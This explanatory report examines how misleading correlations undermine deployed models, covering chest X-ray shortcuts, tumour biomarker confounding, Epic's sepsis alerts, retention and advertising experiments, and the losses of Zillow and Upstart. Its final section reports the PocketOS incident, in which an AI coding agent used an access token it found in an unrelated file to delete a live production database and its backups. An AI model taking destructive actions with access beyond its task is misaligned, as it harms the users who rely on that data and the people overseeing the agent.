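As the hospital's identity became more useful in training, the model scored higher on images from the hospitals it was trained on and lower on images from elsewhere. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the figures for Indiana are imprecise, but even the upper end of the last figure's margin of error (0.730) is far below 0.899.

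Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the risk. Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell the two departments' images apart without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so the type of scanner was a clue to the diagnosis. The researchers noticed the difference only after looking through the images by hand.

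Two years later, many teams were training models to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They often took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built models the same way, with positive images from scientific papers and websites and negative images from the NIH. The models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Models trained on the Spanish images, which looked much safer because they all came from one region, did just as poorly when tested on the first set.

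DeGrave and colleagues then altered individual images. When they pasted in a left-right marker in the style common in positive images, the models' estimate of the odds of COVID-19 rose, and it changed more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the estimate. Neither change adds any sign of disease to the lungs, so the test shows directly that the models were responding to something else. However, an auditor must first identify a feature to test. DeGrave and colleagues did this with heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a prediction, and with a second kind of network that redraws negative images to look positive.

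They also warn against relying on external validation alone. In both of their collections, patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images. A model that used position would keep some of its accuracy in Spain, and the hospital testing it there would take that accuracy as a sign that the model had learned to recognize the disease.

### Chest drains

Some shortcuts are present in every hospital because they come from standard treatment. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that lets trapped air escape and shows up clearly on an X-ray. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) explains that popular image collections include many X-rays taken after treatment, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. It will then be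 less accurate for untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. Testing at a second hospital may not expose the problem, since doctors there use drains too. An auditor has to compare the model's accuracy on patients with and without drains.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case by training a classifier on 1,152 X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did. They then tested it on four groups of only 25 patients each, one for each combination of having or not having a collapsed lung and a drain. In its worst group, the classifier was right only 33.3 percent of the time, well below a coin toss. The same classifier trained on balanced data reached 56.0 percent in its worst group, which is still poor, so the drain was not the only problem.

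No hospital used the predictions to treat patients, so these experiments do not show that anyone was harmed. The danger would be greatest in an emergency department that used such a model to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first.

### Errors that average scores hide

The chest X-ray audits made the problem well known, but it persists. One of the largest recent audits concerns cancer. Doctors choose some cancer drugs by testing the tumour for biomarkers, molecular features such as a mutation in a particular gene. Laboratory tests for these take time and money, so developers have trained models to predict them from ordinary microscope images of the tumour. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026) examined such models. According to ecancer, a cancer education charity, the study used more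 than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial tumours.

Biomarkers often occur together. Mutations in the BRAF gene, for instance, are common in tumours with microsatellite instability, a sign that the cells no longer repair their DNA properly. A model trained to find the mutation can learn to recognise the instability instead.

An auditor can detect this by testing the model separately on tumours with the instability and tumours without it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 tumours have the instability, and that 50 of those 100 also have the mutation, compared with 45 of the other 900. A model that recognises only the instability will have an AUC of about 0.74 for the mutation over all 1,000 tumours. Within each group its AUC will be 0.5, no better than guessing, because the instability doesn't vary within the group.

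Dawood and colleagues found this kind of drop in real models. Accuracy fell substantially when they tested only high-grade breast cancers, or only tumours with microsatellite instability. For some biomarkers, the AI systems were right just over 80 percent of the time, while a prediction based only on the tumour's grade, which pathologists record anyway, was right about 75 percent of the time. A hospital that saw only the first figure would greatly overestimate how much the AI adds. The University of Warwick, where Dawood led the work, advises against treating these tools as replacements for molecular testing.

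*Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, a review of 110 studies published up to March 2026, concludes that ordinary tumour images do contain molecular information that AI can extract. Both findings can be true if an image shows some biomarkers clearly and others only through features that tend to occur with them. A low score can also result from inconsistent labels. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* notes that laboratories use different tests for the same biomarker, so a model's prediction may differ from its label because the tests give different results. The review of 110 studies nevertheless identifies the failure of models to carry over to new settings as the central barrier.

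Unlike the cancer researchers, who knew which groups to compare, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has looked for groups that nobody has named. Jarvis (2026) describes the method in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*. The researchers trained thousands of models on data from one setting, such as one hospital's X-rays, and ranked them by accuracy there. They then searched data from a second setting for cases on which the highest-ranked models did worst. The best model in one setting is often the best on average in another, as developers generally assume, but the team found that the best model on average could be the worst one for 6 to 75 percent of the new data. Some chest X-ray models with better overall scores did worse on patients with an enlarged heart or with disease of the lining around the lungs.

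A search designed to find failures will find some, so the researchers tried to separate out the images that are simply hard to classify. The range from 6 to 75 percent is also very wide. Still, the result undermines the common practice of choosing software by average accuracy. A hospital that compares five products this way, even on its own patients, may choose the one that fails most often on a particular kind of patient.

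Auditors have found similar weaknesses in language models. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, rewrote patients' messages without changing the medical facts, for example by adding typing errors, extra spaces or dramatic wording. The four models they tested then advised patients to look after themselves at home 7 to 9 percent more often. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), by a team at Microsoft, removed the pictures from medical exam questions that were supposed to depend on them. Leading models still often chose the right answer, perhaps because the wording gave it away or because they had seen the questions before. A high score on such an exam is therefore weak evidence that a model can read a scan. Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, and the newer ones may behave differently.

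### How well repairs work

Developers who know what the shortcut is can often weaken it considerably. The simplest method is rebalancing, which shows the model more examples of the rare combinations, such as healthy patients with a chest drain. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared rebalancing with several more elaborate methods. In one test, the researchers trained models to detect fluid around the lungs, using images chosen so that the patient's sex matched the diagnosis 95 percent of the time. They then tested the models on images with the link reversed.

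Without repair, the AUC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Rebalancing alone raised it to 0.84. The best methods reached 0.85 by training the network to keep what it learns about the disease separate from what it learns about the patient's sex. Another well-known method, which penalises the network whenever its internal features reveal the patient's sex, reached only 0.64. The successful repairs also raised the AUC on the standard test images, from 0.79 to 0.88.

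Delzer and Bender made the task harder by giving five repair methods very little data. All but one of the training sets had 800 images, of which as few as eight showed a given rare combination. In one test, a model had to recognise tumour tissue in slides from hospitals whose images differed slightly in colour.

| Task | Shortcut | Measure | No repair | Best repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs (Müller and Berens) | Patient's sex | AUC with the link reversed | 0.46 | 0.85 |
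| Deposits in the retina (Müller and Berens) | Artificial image noise | AUC with the link reversed | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Tumour tissue, strong link (Delzer and Bender) | Hospital's colour tint | Average accuracy over groups | 55.3% | 81.3% |
| Tumour tissue, weaker link (Delzer and Bender) | Hospital's colour tint | Average accuracy over groups | 75.4% | 81.8% |

The unrepaired model in the third row was right on 99 percent of its validation images, which developers use to choose between models. In the fourth row, two of the five methods brought no improvement, including the method that did best in the third row. Delzer and Bender also found it hard to tell which repair had worked, because most validation sets contained only two images of each rare combination. A hospital with few unusual patients would have the same problem.

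Most of these methods require someone to have identified the shortcut and labelled the images that contain it. Delzer and Bender tried a tool meant to find shortcuts automatically by sorting images according to the regions that influenced the model. It worked consistently only on artificial pictures of coloured squares. On one set of tumour slides, it picked out a few images with a black bar across them and missed the colour difference that the model was using.

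Fel and colleagues had more success using a language model as the auditor. They broke the chest X-ray network's internal activity into thousands of features and kept the 120 that best separated collapsed lungs from others. They asked the language model to score how likely each feature was to be irrelevant to the disease. Without any labels for drains, it flagged features that responded to drains, heart-monitor leads, printed text and the borders of the image. When the researchers trained the classifier to ignore these features, its accuracy in the worst group matched or exceeded the 56.0 percent from balanced training. They still relied on human labels for drains in a small set of patients to choose the settings.

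A repair can also interfere with later audits. Fel and colleagues penalised a network for relying on the background in photographs of birds. The network sometimes began storing the same information in a form that the original detector could not find, although a newly trained detector could find it in most of their experiments. An engineer who checks a repaired model with the same tool that guided the repair may therefore miss a shortcut that the model still uses.

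Reducing a model's bias at one hospital may not reduce it at others. Trafton (2024), in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, reports on an MIT study of chest X-ray models that diagnosed some groups of patients less accurately than others. The models that best predicted a patient's race or sex from the X-ray tended to have the largest gaps in accuracy. Retraining narrowed the gaps for patients at the Boston hospital that supplied the data, but when the researchers tested the retrained models on images from five other datasets, some had large gaps again.

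### What a clinician could notice in one case

In 2024, Hill, Koback and Schilling trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided drinking beer or eating refried beans. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, their paper, traces these results to confounders that leave signs in the image, such as the clinic where the patient had the X-ray. Both diets and X-ray machines vary from place to place. The researchers could not remove the signs just by preprocessing the images.

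The beer model is obviously absurd only because of what it is supposed to predict. Suppose the same network, with the same AUC of 0.73, were said to predict which patients would need a new knee within five years. A surgeon looking at one X-ray and one risk score would find the score plausible and see nothing wrong in the image. The error would be visible only to someone who compared clinics or asked what else the network could predict.

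Some shortcuts are easier for people to see than others. A radiologist can spot a chest drain immediately, and a doctor usually knows that a patient has asthma. The marks of a particular scanner are much harder to see because they can be spread across the whole image, and Zech's team needed a large collection to notice them. Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior researcher on the MIT studies, told Trafton that radiologists cannot detect a patient's race from a chest X-ray, although models can.

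A clinician can still catch the mistake without seeing the shortcut. If a model misses a collapsed lung because the X-ray shows no chest drain, a radiologist who reads the X-ray independently may see the collapse and overrule the model. The asthma error would also have been fairly easy to catch, because a doctor who saw an asthmatic patient with pneumonia rated "low risk" would have had good reason to doubt the rating. Experiments can measure how often physicians catch such errors.

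Action review is much weaker when the clinician has no independent way to judge the answer. A pathologist cannot confirm a BRAF mutation by looking at the slide again, and a surgeon cannot tell whether a knee will fail in five years, so having them approve each prediction would catch very few errors. A hospital that wanted to use the tumour model could send a random sample of its slides for molecular testing each month and compare the results with the model's predictions, separately for tumours with and without microsatellite instability.

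## Outcomes of systems in use in hospitals and business

Most of the models in the X-ray audits never guided anyone's care. Systems in daily use leave records of what they recommended and what happened next, so those records can show the harm a bad correlation does. But they don't show what would have happened under a different decision. If a phone company calls a customer with an offer and the customer stays, nobody can tell whether that customer would have stayed anyway. A randomized test solves this by choosing at random who gets the call. If the groups are large, a difference in the share of customers who stay can be attributed to the call.

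### A health algorithm that predicted bills

American health systems buy software that identifies patients with complex needs so that staff can offer them extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one such product, which affected millions of patients. The software ranked patients by the predicted cost of their care, as a proxy for how ill they were.

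The researchers found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score, based on signs of uncontrolled illness. The health system spent less on Black patients because of unequal access to care, so the software gave them lower scores than equally sick White patients.

According to *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. These figures come from a calculation on existing records, and no hospital had tried the corrected score on its patients.

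The problem was the label, so a developer could keep the same records and training method but predict illness instead of cost. Suppose two patients each have four chronic diseases, but one cost $12,000 last year and the other $8,000 because the nearest clinic is two hours away. A model trained on cost ranks the second patient lower, while a model trained to predict the number of diseases ranks them equally. But the records include only diagnosed diseases, and people who rarely see a doctor probably have more undiagnosed ones. Changing the label may therefore only narrow the gap.

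A nurse who approved each enrolment would have been unlikely to notice the problem. The score could be a good forecast of that patient's bills, and the patients it harmed were mostly further down the list, which nobody was checking. Finding the error required a review of the model that compared thousands of patients with equal scores.

### How a sepsis alarm can repeat a doctor's suspicion

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites evidence that each hour's delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4 percent increase in mortality. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to hospitals, released a model to warn staff of sepsis early, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

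The model did poorly in several independent tests cited in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). One of them, published by Wong and other colleagues in 2021, found that the model ranked patients poorly and gave inaccurate risk estimates. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that other Epic models also scored lower in outside validations than in the company's own figures, and that the results varied greatly between studies.

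One of the model's inputs was whether the patient had received antibiotics. Antibiotic treatment reflects what a doctor already suspects, as do a surgeon's ink marks around a spot on the skin.

A hypothetical sepsis model raises an alarm only when a doctor orders antibiotics. Of 1,000 patients, 100 develop sepsis. Doctors order antibiotics early for 80 of those 100 and for 90 of the other 900. The model catches 80 percent of the sepsis cases and raises no alarm for 90 percent of the other patients, which gives it an AUC of 0.85. But every correct alarm comes after a doctor has already acted, and the model raises no alarm for the 20 patients who needed one because doctors had missed their sepsis.

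Researchers can detect this fault by discarding every prediction made after the doctors began to act. The imaginary model's AUC then drops to 0.5, because it gives every patient the same score before the orders. Kamran and colleagues published an evaluation of this kind in 2024, scoring sepsis models on predictions made before treatment began. Wong's team later applied a similar test to both versions of Epic's model and reported that the original did not maintain even moderate performance.

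### The newer sepsis model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses many small decision trees instead of the original formula, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, using the scores it produced while in service. Both versions scored each patient every 15 minutes. For the stricter test, the researchers counted only scores produced before the first order for antibiotics, a body fluid culture or a blood test for lactate, which doctors use to look for sepsis.

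| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because they began too early | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

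The new version's AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 under the stricter test, so it does more than repeat the doctors' orders. In the cases it caught, it was ahead of the clinicians by a median of between 1.4 and 7.1 hours. The original version had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same visits.

The stricter test may still overstate the model's performance. The new version's inputs include nurses' assessments, procedures and the drugs that patients receive, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. A nurse who is worried about a patient may check the pulse more often or call for a colleague an hour before anyone orders a culture. If the model's inputs reflect that worry, it can appear to detect the problem before staff who were already concerned.

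The definition of sepsis can also distort a model's measured accuracy. A patient counted as a case only if doctors had ordered both a culture and antibiotics and the patient's organs were failing. Patients whose sepsis nobody treated therefore counted as not having it, and a correct alert for one of them counted as a false alarm. An alert could also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics for a patient whose organs were failing from some other cause, and that patient would then count as a sepsis case the model had correctly predicted.

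This could also bias the comparison between the versions, because the new one sent alerts during the study while the original ran silently. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the alerts may have inflated the new model's accuracy, but note that sepsis rates did not change after the switch and that the hospitals had already been using alerts from the older version. They would have preferred to run both models silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

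Even a model with a good AUC gives staff many false alarms, because sepsis is rare. Among 1,000 Michigan patients in the study, about 41 had sepsis. At the score threshold that catches 60 percent of them, the model flags roughly 190 patients, of whom 25 have sepsis. When the goal is to find patients who will develop sepsis within 12 hours, there were between 21 and 35 alerts for every true case across the four systems. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but does not make any single alert more reliable. After twenty false alarms in a row, a nurse has some reason to check the next alert less carefully.

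Hospitals also need different alarm thresholds to catch the same share of cases. A threshold of 37 catches 60 percent of cases at Emory, but Michigan needs a threshold of 14, so a hospital that copied Emory's setting could miss many patients. The model did worse at the two large referral centres, where patients have more complicated illnesses and sepsis often begins later in the stay. Epic advises against using its scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available, and the study left out patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42 percent of cases there, not 60.

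The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. A model can identify sepsis hours early without helping patients if staff ignore its alerts or would have treated the same patients in time anyway. Measuring the effect on deaths would require a trial like the one van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend, which randomly assigns the alerts to some wards or doctors and not others.

### Customers who leave and customers whom an offer keeps

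Companies try to keep customers with discounts, gifts or better contracts, and usually choose whom to contact by using a model to predict who is likely to leave. In *Retention Futility: Targeting High-Risk Customers Might be Ineffective*, published in 2018, the marketing researcher Eva Ascarza asked whether those are the right people to contact. According to the American Marketing Association (2019), which gave the paper an award, she concluded that companies should rank customers by *lift*, or how much an offer improves the chance that they stay, rather than by their risk of leaving.

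The evidence comes from field experiments with more than 14,000 customers, according to a summary of Harvard Business Review's *Research* (2021). Some of the data came from a wireless provider. The analysis combined the experiments' results with customers' past behaviour and personal details to find which customers responded best to a given offer.

To measure lift, a company can make the offer to a random half of its customers and compare similar people in the two halves. Suppose the results look like this, with the figures scaled to 1,000 customers in each group:

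| Predicted risk of leaving | Leave without the offer | Leave with the offer | Customers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 480 | 20 |
| Medium | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| Low | 50 | 80 | −30 |

The model ranks the customers correctly here, since the high-risk customers do leave most often. But many of them have already decided to leave, and the same budget would keep four times as many customers if spent on the medium-risk group. In the low-risk group, the offer drives 30 customers away.

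A company could run an experiment and still miss this. Harvard Business Review describes a common practice in which marketers select the customers most likely to leave and then test an offer only on them. With the numbers in the table, that test would show the offer works, because it cuts departures from 500 to 480. The marketers would have no reason to look further, since the test includes nobody from the medium group.

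A real retention campaign produced a negative result like the one in the last row. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, by Raghuram Iyengar, Martin Schleicher and Ascarza, reports a field experiment at a company that recommended different price plans to its customers in order to keep them. Such campaigns frequently have the opposite effect, according to Knowledge at Wharton, which interviewed Iyengar about the work. In MediaPost's *Customer Retention Efforts Can Backfire*, Ascarza attributes this to inertia. Many people stay with a provider because they never think about it, and a call about their contract makes them start comparing prices.

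Lift alone can also mislead a company if some customers are worth much more than others. An offer that costs $10 and cuts the chance of leaving by 3 percentage points brings in an expected $30 from a customer worth $1,000, a gain of $20. From a customer worth $100, even a cut of 8 points brings in $8, so the company loses $2. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* trains a model to rank customers by this expected gain after costs. In two field experiments, campaigns that followed its ranking were significantly more profitable than those based on competing models.

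These experiments measured the effect of the bad correlation by comparing how many customers stayed when a campaign targeted those most likely to leave and when it targeted those whose risk of leaving it was expected to reduce most. A supervisor approving each call in the first campaign could not have found this difference, because every customer on the list might well leave.

### Advertising estimates checked against experiments

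Advertisers have a similar problem on a larger scale. They want to know how many sales an advertisement caused, but *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) notes that few online campaigns use randomized tests. Most advertisers instead compare people who saw the advertisement with people who did not, and adjust for differences such as age or past purchases.

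The comparison is risky because Facebook's software chooses who sees each advertisement instead of assigning people at random. People who spend more time online may both see more advertisements and buy more online. If the adjustment leaves out the factors that led the software to choose those people, the advertisement can look more effective than it is, as some of eBay's did.

Facebook also runs randomized tests, so researchers could apply the usual methods to the same campaigns and check the results against those tests. Gordon and colleagues made an early comparison in 2016, using 12 American tests with 1.4 billion ad impressions. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) extended the work to 663 experiments, with modern methods and more than 5,000 facts about each user to adjust for.

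The measure is again lift, here the percentage by which the advertisement raises the number of people who take a given action. If 100 people in a group would buy without the advertisement and 106 buy with it, the lift is 6 percent.

| Step towards a purchase | Median lift in the randomized tests | Median error of the other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 28% | 115 points |
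| Middle | 19% | 107 points |
| Late, such as buying | 6% | 62 points |

The typical error for the last step is about ten times the typical effect. Suppose a shop would earn $1 million from an audience without advertising, and a campaign costs $100,000. With a lift of 6 percent, the campaign brings in an extra $60,000, for a net loss of $40,000. An analyst whose estimate is 62 percentage points too high will report a gain of $680,000 before costs and recommend a bigger budget. If the estimate is 62 points too low, the analyst will conclude that the advertisements drove away more than half of the customers.

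The table gives absolute errors, so it does not show how often the estimates were too high. The errors also come from one company, and advertisements elsewhere may reach people less selectively. Still, the result is strong evidence against relying on large amounts of data to remove a confounder. Gordon and colleagues conclude that such methods may not work until advertising platforms record details of the automated auctions that decide who sees each advertisement.

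Randomized tests also have drawbacks. The advertiser has to withhold the advertisement from some likely buyers and needs a very large audience to distinguish a small effect from chance. The 12 early tests covered 435 million observations of users. A small firm that sells machine parts to 300 factories could not run a test nearly that precise.

### Zillow's losses on houses

Sometimes the only record of a failed system is the company's accounts. Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses from their owners in 2018. Its software helped estimate each house's value, and the company made a cash offer. If the owner accepted, Zillow renovated and resold the house. Zillow stopped in November 2021 and dismissed about a quarter of its staff.

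Zillow reduced the recorded value of its houses by about $304 million in the third quarter of 2021 because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back (Zillow, 2021). The write-down for the whole year was $407.9 million, according to Zillow's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to the US financial regulator. The company sold 15,436 houses that year at an average price of $387,600, and the division that bought and sold them lost $881 million before tax. At the end, Zillow was losing about $25,000 on each house it sold, not counting interest, which was less than it had feared (The Real Deal, 2022).

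The company can reverse a house purchase by selling the house again, and these figures give a rough idea of what it cost to do this several thousand times. They do not show why the purchases were bad. The company and outsiders have offered several explanations, and a misleading correlation is only one of them.

#### Forecast error

Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, blamed forecasting and told investors that its unpredictability "far exceeds what we anticipated". The profit or loss per house was on track to swing by about 12 percentage points between the second and fourth quarters, according to RealTrends (2021). That is about $46,500 on a house at the average price.

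The market did change quickly. According to Bank of America figures reported by Fortune (2021), sales of houses priced between $250,000 and $500,000 were 48 percent higher in May 2021 than a year earlier, but that growth later fell to about 3 percent. Zillow seems to have been most active in this price range. Court documents described in Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed* allege that the software had made the opposite mistake in June, when it underestimated how fast prices were rising and Zillow bought fewer houses than planned. A model that projects recent price changes forward would make both errors, estimating too low while price rises speed up and too high once they slow down. Zillow's model is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check whether it worked this way.

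The annual report also mentions a shortage of capacity, the pandemic, and problems with labour and supplies. Holding a house for months until a builder is available costs money and makes its resale price harder to predict.

#### Adverse selection

Zillow's published estimates of house values had a median error of 2.65 percent for houses on the market and 7.26 percent for other houses. For an average-priced house, those errors are about $10,300 and $28,100. The first figure is probably lower because the asking price reflects an estate agent's judgement, much as an antibiotic order reflects a doctor's. A company that approaches owners before they list their houses has no asking price to use in its estimates.

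A buyer can lose money even if its software values houses correctly on average. Owners decide which offers to accept, so the houses that the software overvalues may not balance those that it undervalues. In *Flip Flop* (Kiger, 2021), Amit Seru, a finance professor at Stanford, explains that the owner of an unusually good house finds an average offer too low, while the owner of a house with hidden faults is delighted with it. Economists call this *adverse selection*.

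In a hypothetical group of 100 houses that look identical in the records, half are worth $420,000 and half $380,000 because of things like road noise or the state of the neighbours' gardens. The software correctly estimates the average value at $400,000, and the company offers that to every owner. If 80 percent of those who accept own the less valuable kind, the houses the company buys are worth $388,000 on average, and it loses an average of $12,000 on each. The link between a house's features and its price held for houses in general but not for those whose owners accepted.

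This correlation is misleading, and an ordinary test on past sales would not reveal it. But other companies in the business seem to have survived it. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2022), in *Why is Intermediating Houses So Difficult?*, found that such companies resold houses for about 5 percent more than they had paid. They kept to places where houses sell quickly and automated valuations are fairly accurate. Seru, who co-wrote the paper, thinks Zillow went wrong partly by entering the market late and buying less standard houses in the hope that its valuations would be good enough.

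#### Management choice

Seru also told Kiger that Zillow had begun to bid more for standard houses than its own model recommended. Investors who sued the company make the same accusation in more detail. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024) summarises their complaint. They allege that Zillow was falling behind its competitors and, to reach a target of 5,000 houses a month, started "Project Ketchup", under which purchasing managers raised the software's offers by as much as 7 percent. Purchases more than doubled in one quarter, according to the complaint. The project also cut what Zillow paid builders, many of whom then took on less work or refused new jobs, and unsold houses piled up.

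For a house that the software valued at $387,600, an extra 7 percent is about $27,000, slightly more than the average loss The Real Deal reported. If most houses had received the largest increase, the managers' decision could account for nearly the whole loss. But the complaint gives 7 percent as a maximum, and the judge was deciding whether investors could sue as a group, not whether the accusations were true.

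The investor lawsuit against Zillow is unlikely to show whether the losses came from the software or from the managers. In October 2026, the company agreed to pay $212.5 million to end the case, subject to the court's approval (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). The dispute was about whether Zillow had misled its shareholders, which it could have done whatever caused the losses.

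The timing points towards forecast error and management choices as causes. Adverse selection was a risk from the programme's first day, so it does not by itself explain why a business that looked healthy in the second quarter was collapsing by the fourth. It could have worsened as Zillow bought less typical houses, and rising prices could have hidden it earlier. The public accounts combine all of these losses in a single write-down.

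#### How the causes could be separated

Zillow could have learned more from data that it already collected. Its database of more than 135 million American homes includes their sale prices. When an owner refused an offer and sold to someone else, the company could therefore see what the house had fetched. Some invented averages show how this would help:

| | Average per house |
|---|---|
| Software's forecast of the resale price | $400,000 |
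| Price paid after managers add 5% | $420,000 |
| Later sale price of all houses that received an offer | $392,000 |
| Later sale price of the houses the company bought | $384,000 |

The company loses $36,000 on each house it buys, but its accounts would show only that total. Of the $36,000, $20,000 comes from the managers' increase, $8,000 from a forecast that was too high for houses in general, and $8,000 from adverse selection, because the owners who accepted had worse houses than those who refused.

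In practice the division would be less clear, because some owners who refuse an offer never sell, and renovation raises the price of the houses the company buys. A higher offer also persuades more owners of good houses to accept, so the managers' increase would reduce adverse selection but raise costs. To measure that trade-off, the company could add 5 percent to a random half of its offers for a few months and compare the results.

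### A cautious lending model in 2025

In a more recent case, a model may have refused too much business. Upstart runs an online loan marketplace and uses AI to decide whom to approve and at what interest rate. In the third quarter of 2025 it received more than 2 million applications, the most in over three years. But Upstart (2025) told investors that signs of a weaker economy had led its risk models to approve fewer people and set higher rates. The share of applications that became loans fell from 23.9 percent to 20.6 percent.

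American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* reports that Upstart's loans came to $2.9 billion, below the $3.3 billion that analysts had expected, and that its share price fell 14.8 percent. Upstart's chief executive, Dave Girouard, conceded that the model was "overreacting", which is hard to reconcile with his statement in the results announcement that the AI was "performing exactly as designed".

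Both could be true if the design was too sensitive. The company's index of economic risk had risen only modestly in July and August. Similar rises may have preceded waves of unpaid loans in the past, and this one may have been harmless. Or perhaps the model was right, and the rejected applicants would have defaulted. The company's good results on existing loans don't show which explanation is correct, because the company, like any lender, has no record of whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

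Upstart made 428,056 loans in the quarter. It would have made about 69,000 more from the same applications at the previous quarter's conversion rate. Some of those applicants probably weren't rejected but turned down loans because of a higher interest rate, and the mix of applicants may also have changed.

To test whether the caution was justified, the marketplace could approve a random 1 in 50 of the applicants whom the tighter rules exclude, on the old terms, and see how many repay. If the tighter rules accounted for all 69,000 missing loans, the test would involve about 1,400 loans. At the quarter's average of roughly $6,800 each, they would total a little over $9 million, and only part of that would be lost even if the model's risk estimates were correct. By comparison, the company's lending that quarter was $400 million less than analysts had expected.

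## Incident reports on stored data and physical equipment

Zillow's bad purchases built up over several months, and its managers could have stopped buying at any time. Software that controls a database or a car can cause damage in seconds. Reports of such incidents describe what the software did, what it had permission to do and whether anyone could have stopped it. Many also identify a cause, which is seldom a bad correlation.

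### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The database was on servers PocketOS rented from Railway, a hosting company. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to Friday, April 24. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted the next day.

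The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it encountered a mismatch in the login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage space that holds a database. It needed an access token to do this, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web addresses, but Railway accepted it for any command, including deletion.

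The agent then sent one command to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs control the service. The command identified the volume only by a code beginning "3d2c42fb", so nothing in it showed that the volume held live data. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume, along with the backups stored inside it, in nine seconds.

The newest backup that PocketOS could still reach was three months old. Restoring it got the company's customers working again, but without any bookings or sign-ups from those three months. On Saturday morning, people came to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

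PocketOS got its data back, though accounts differ, mostly because they were written at different times. When Crane published his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (OECD, 2026), a machine-written entry in a public list of incidents, reports "significant data loss". But *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had recovered the data, and that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed this to ABC News. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, also says that the customer has all its data back. Crane's announcement is strong evidence of the recovery because he had been publicly furious with Railway and had good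 reason to dispute its account.

Both men say the restoration took 30 minutes. They are counting from the moment they got in touch, not from the deletion.

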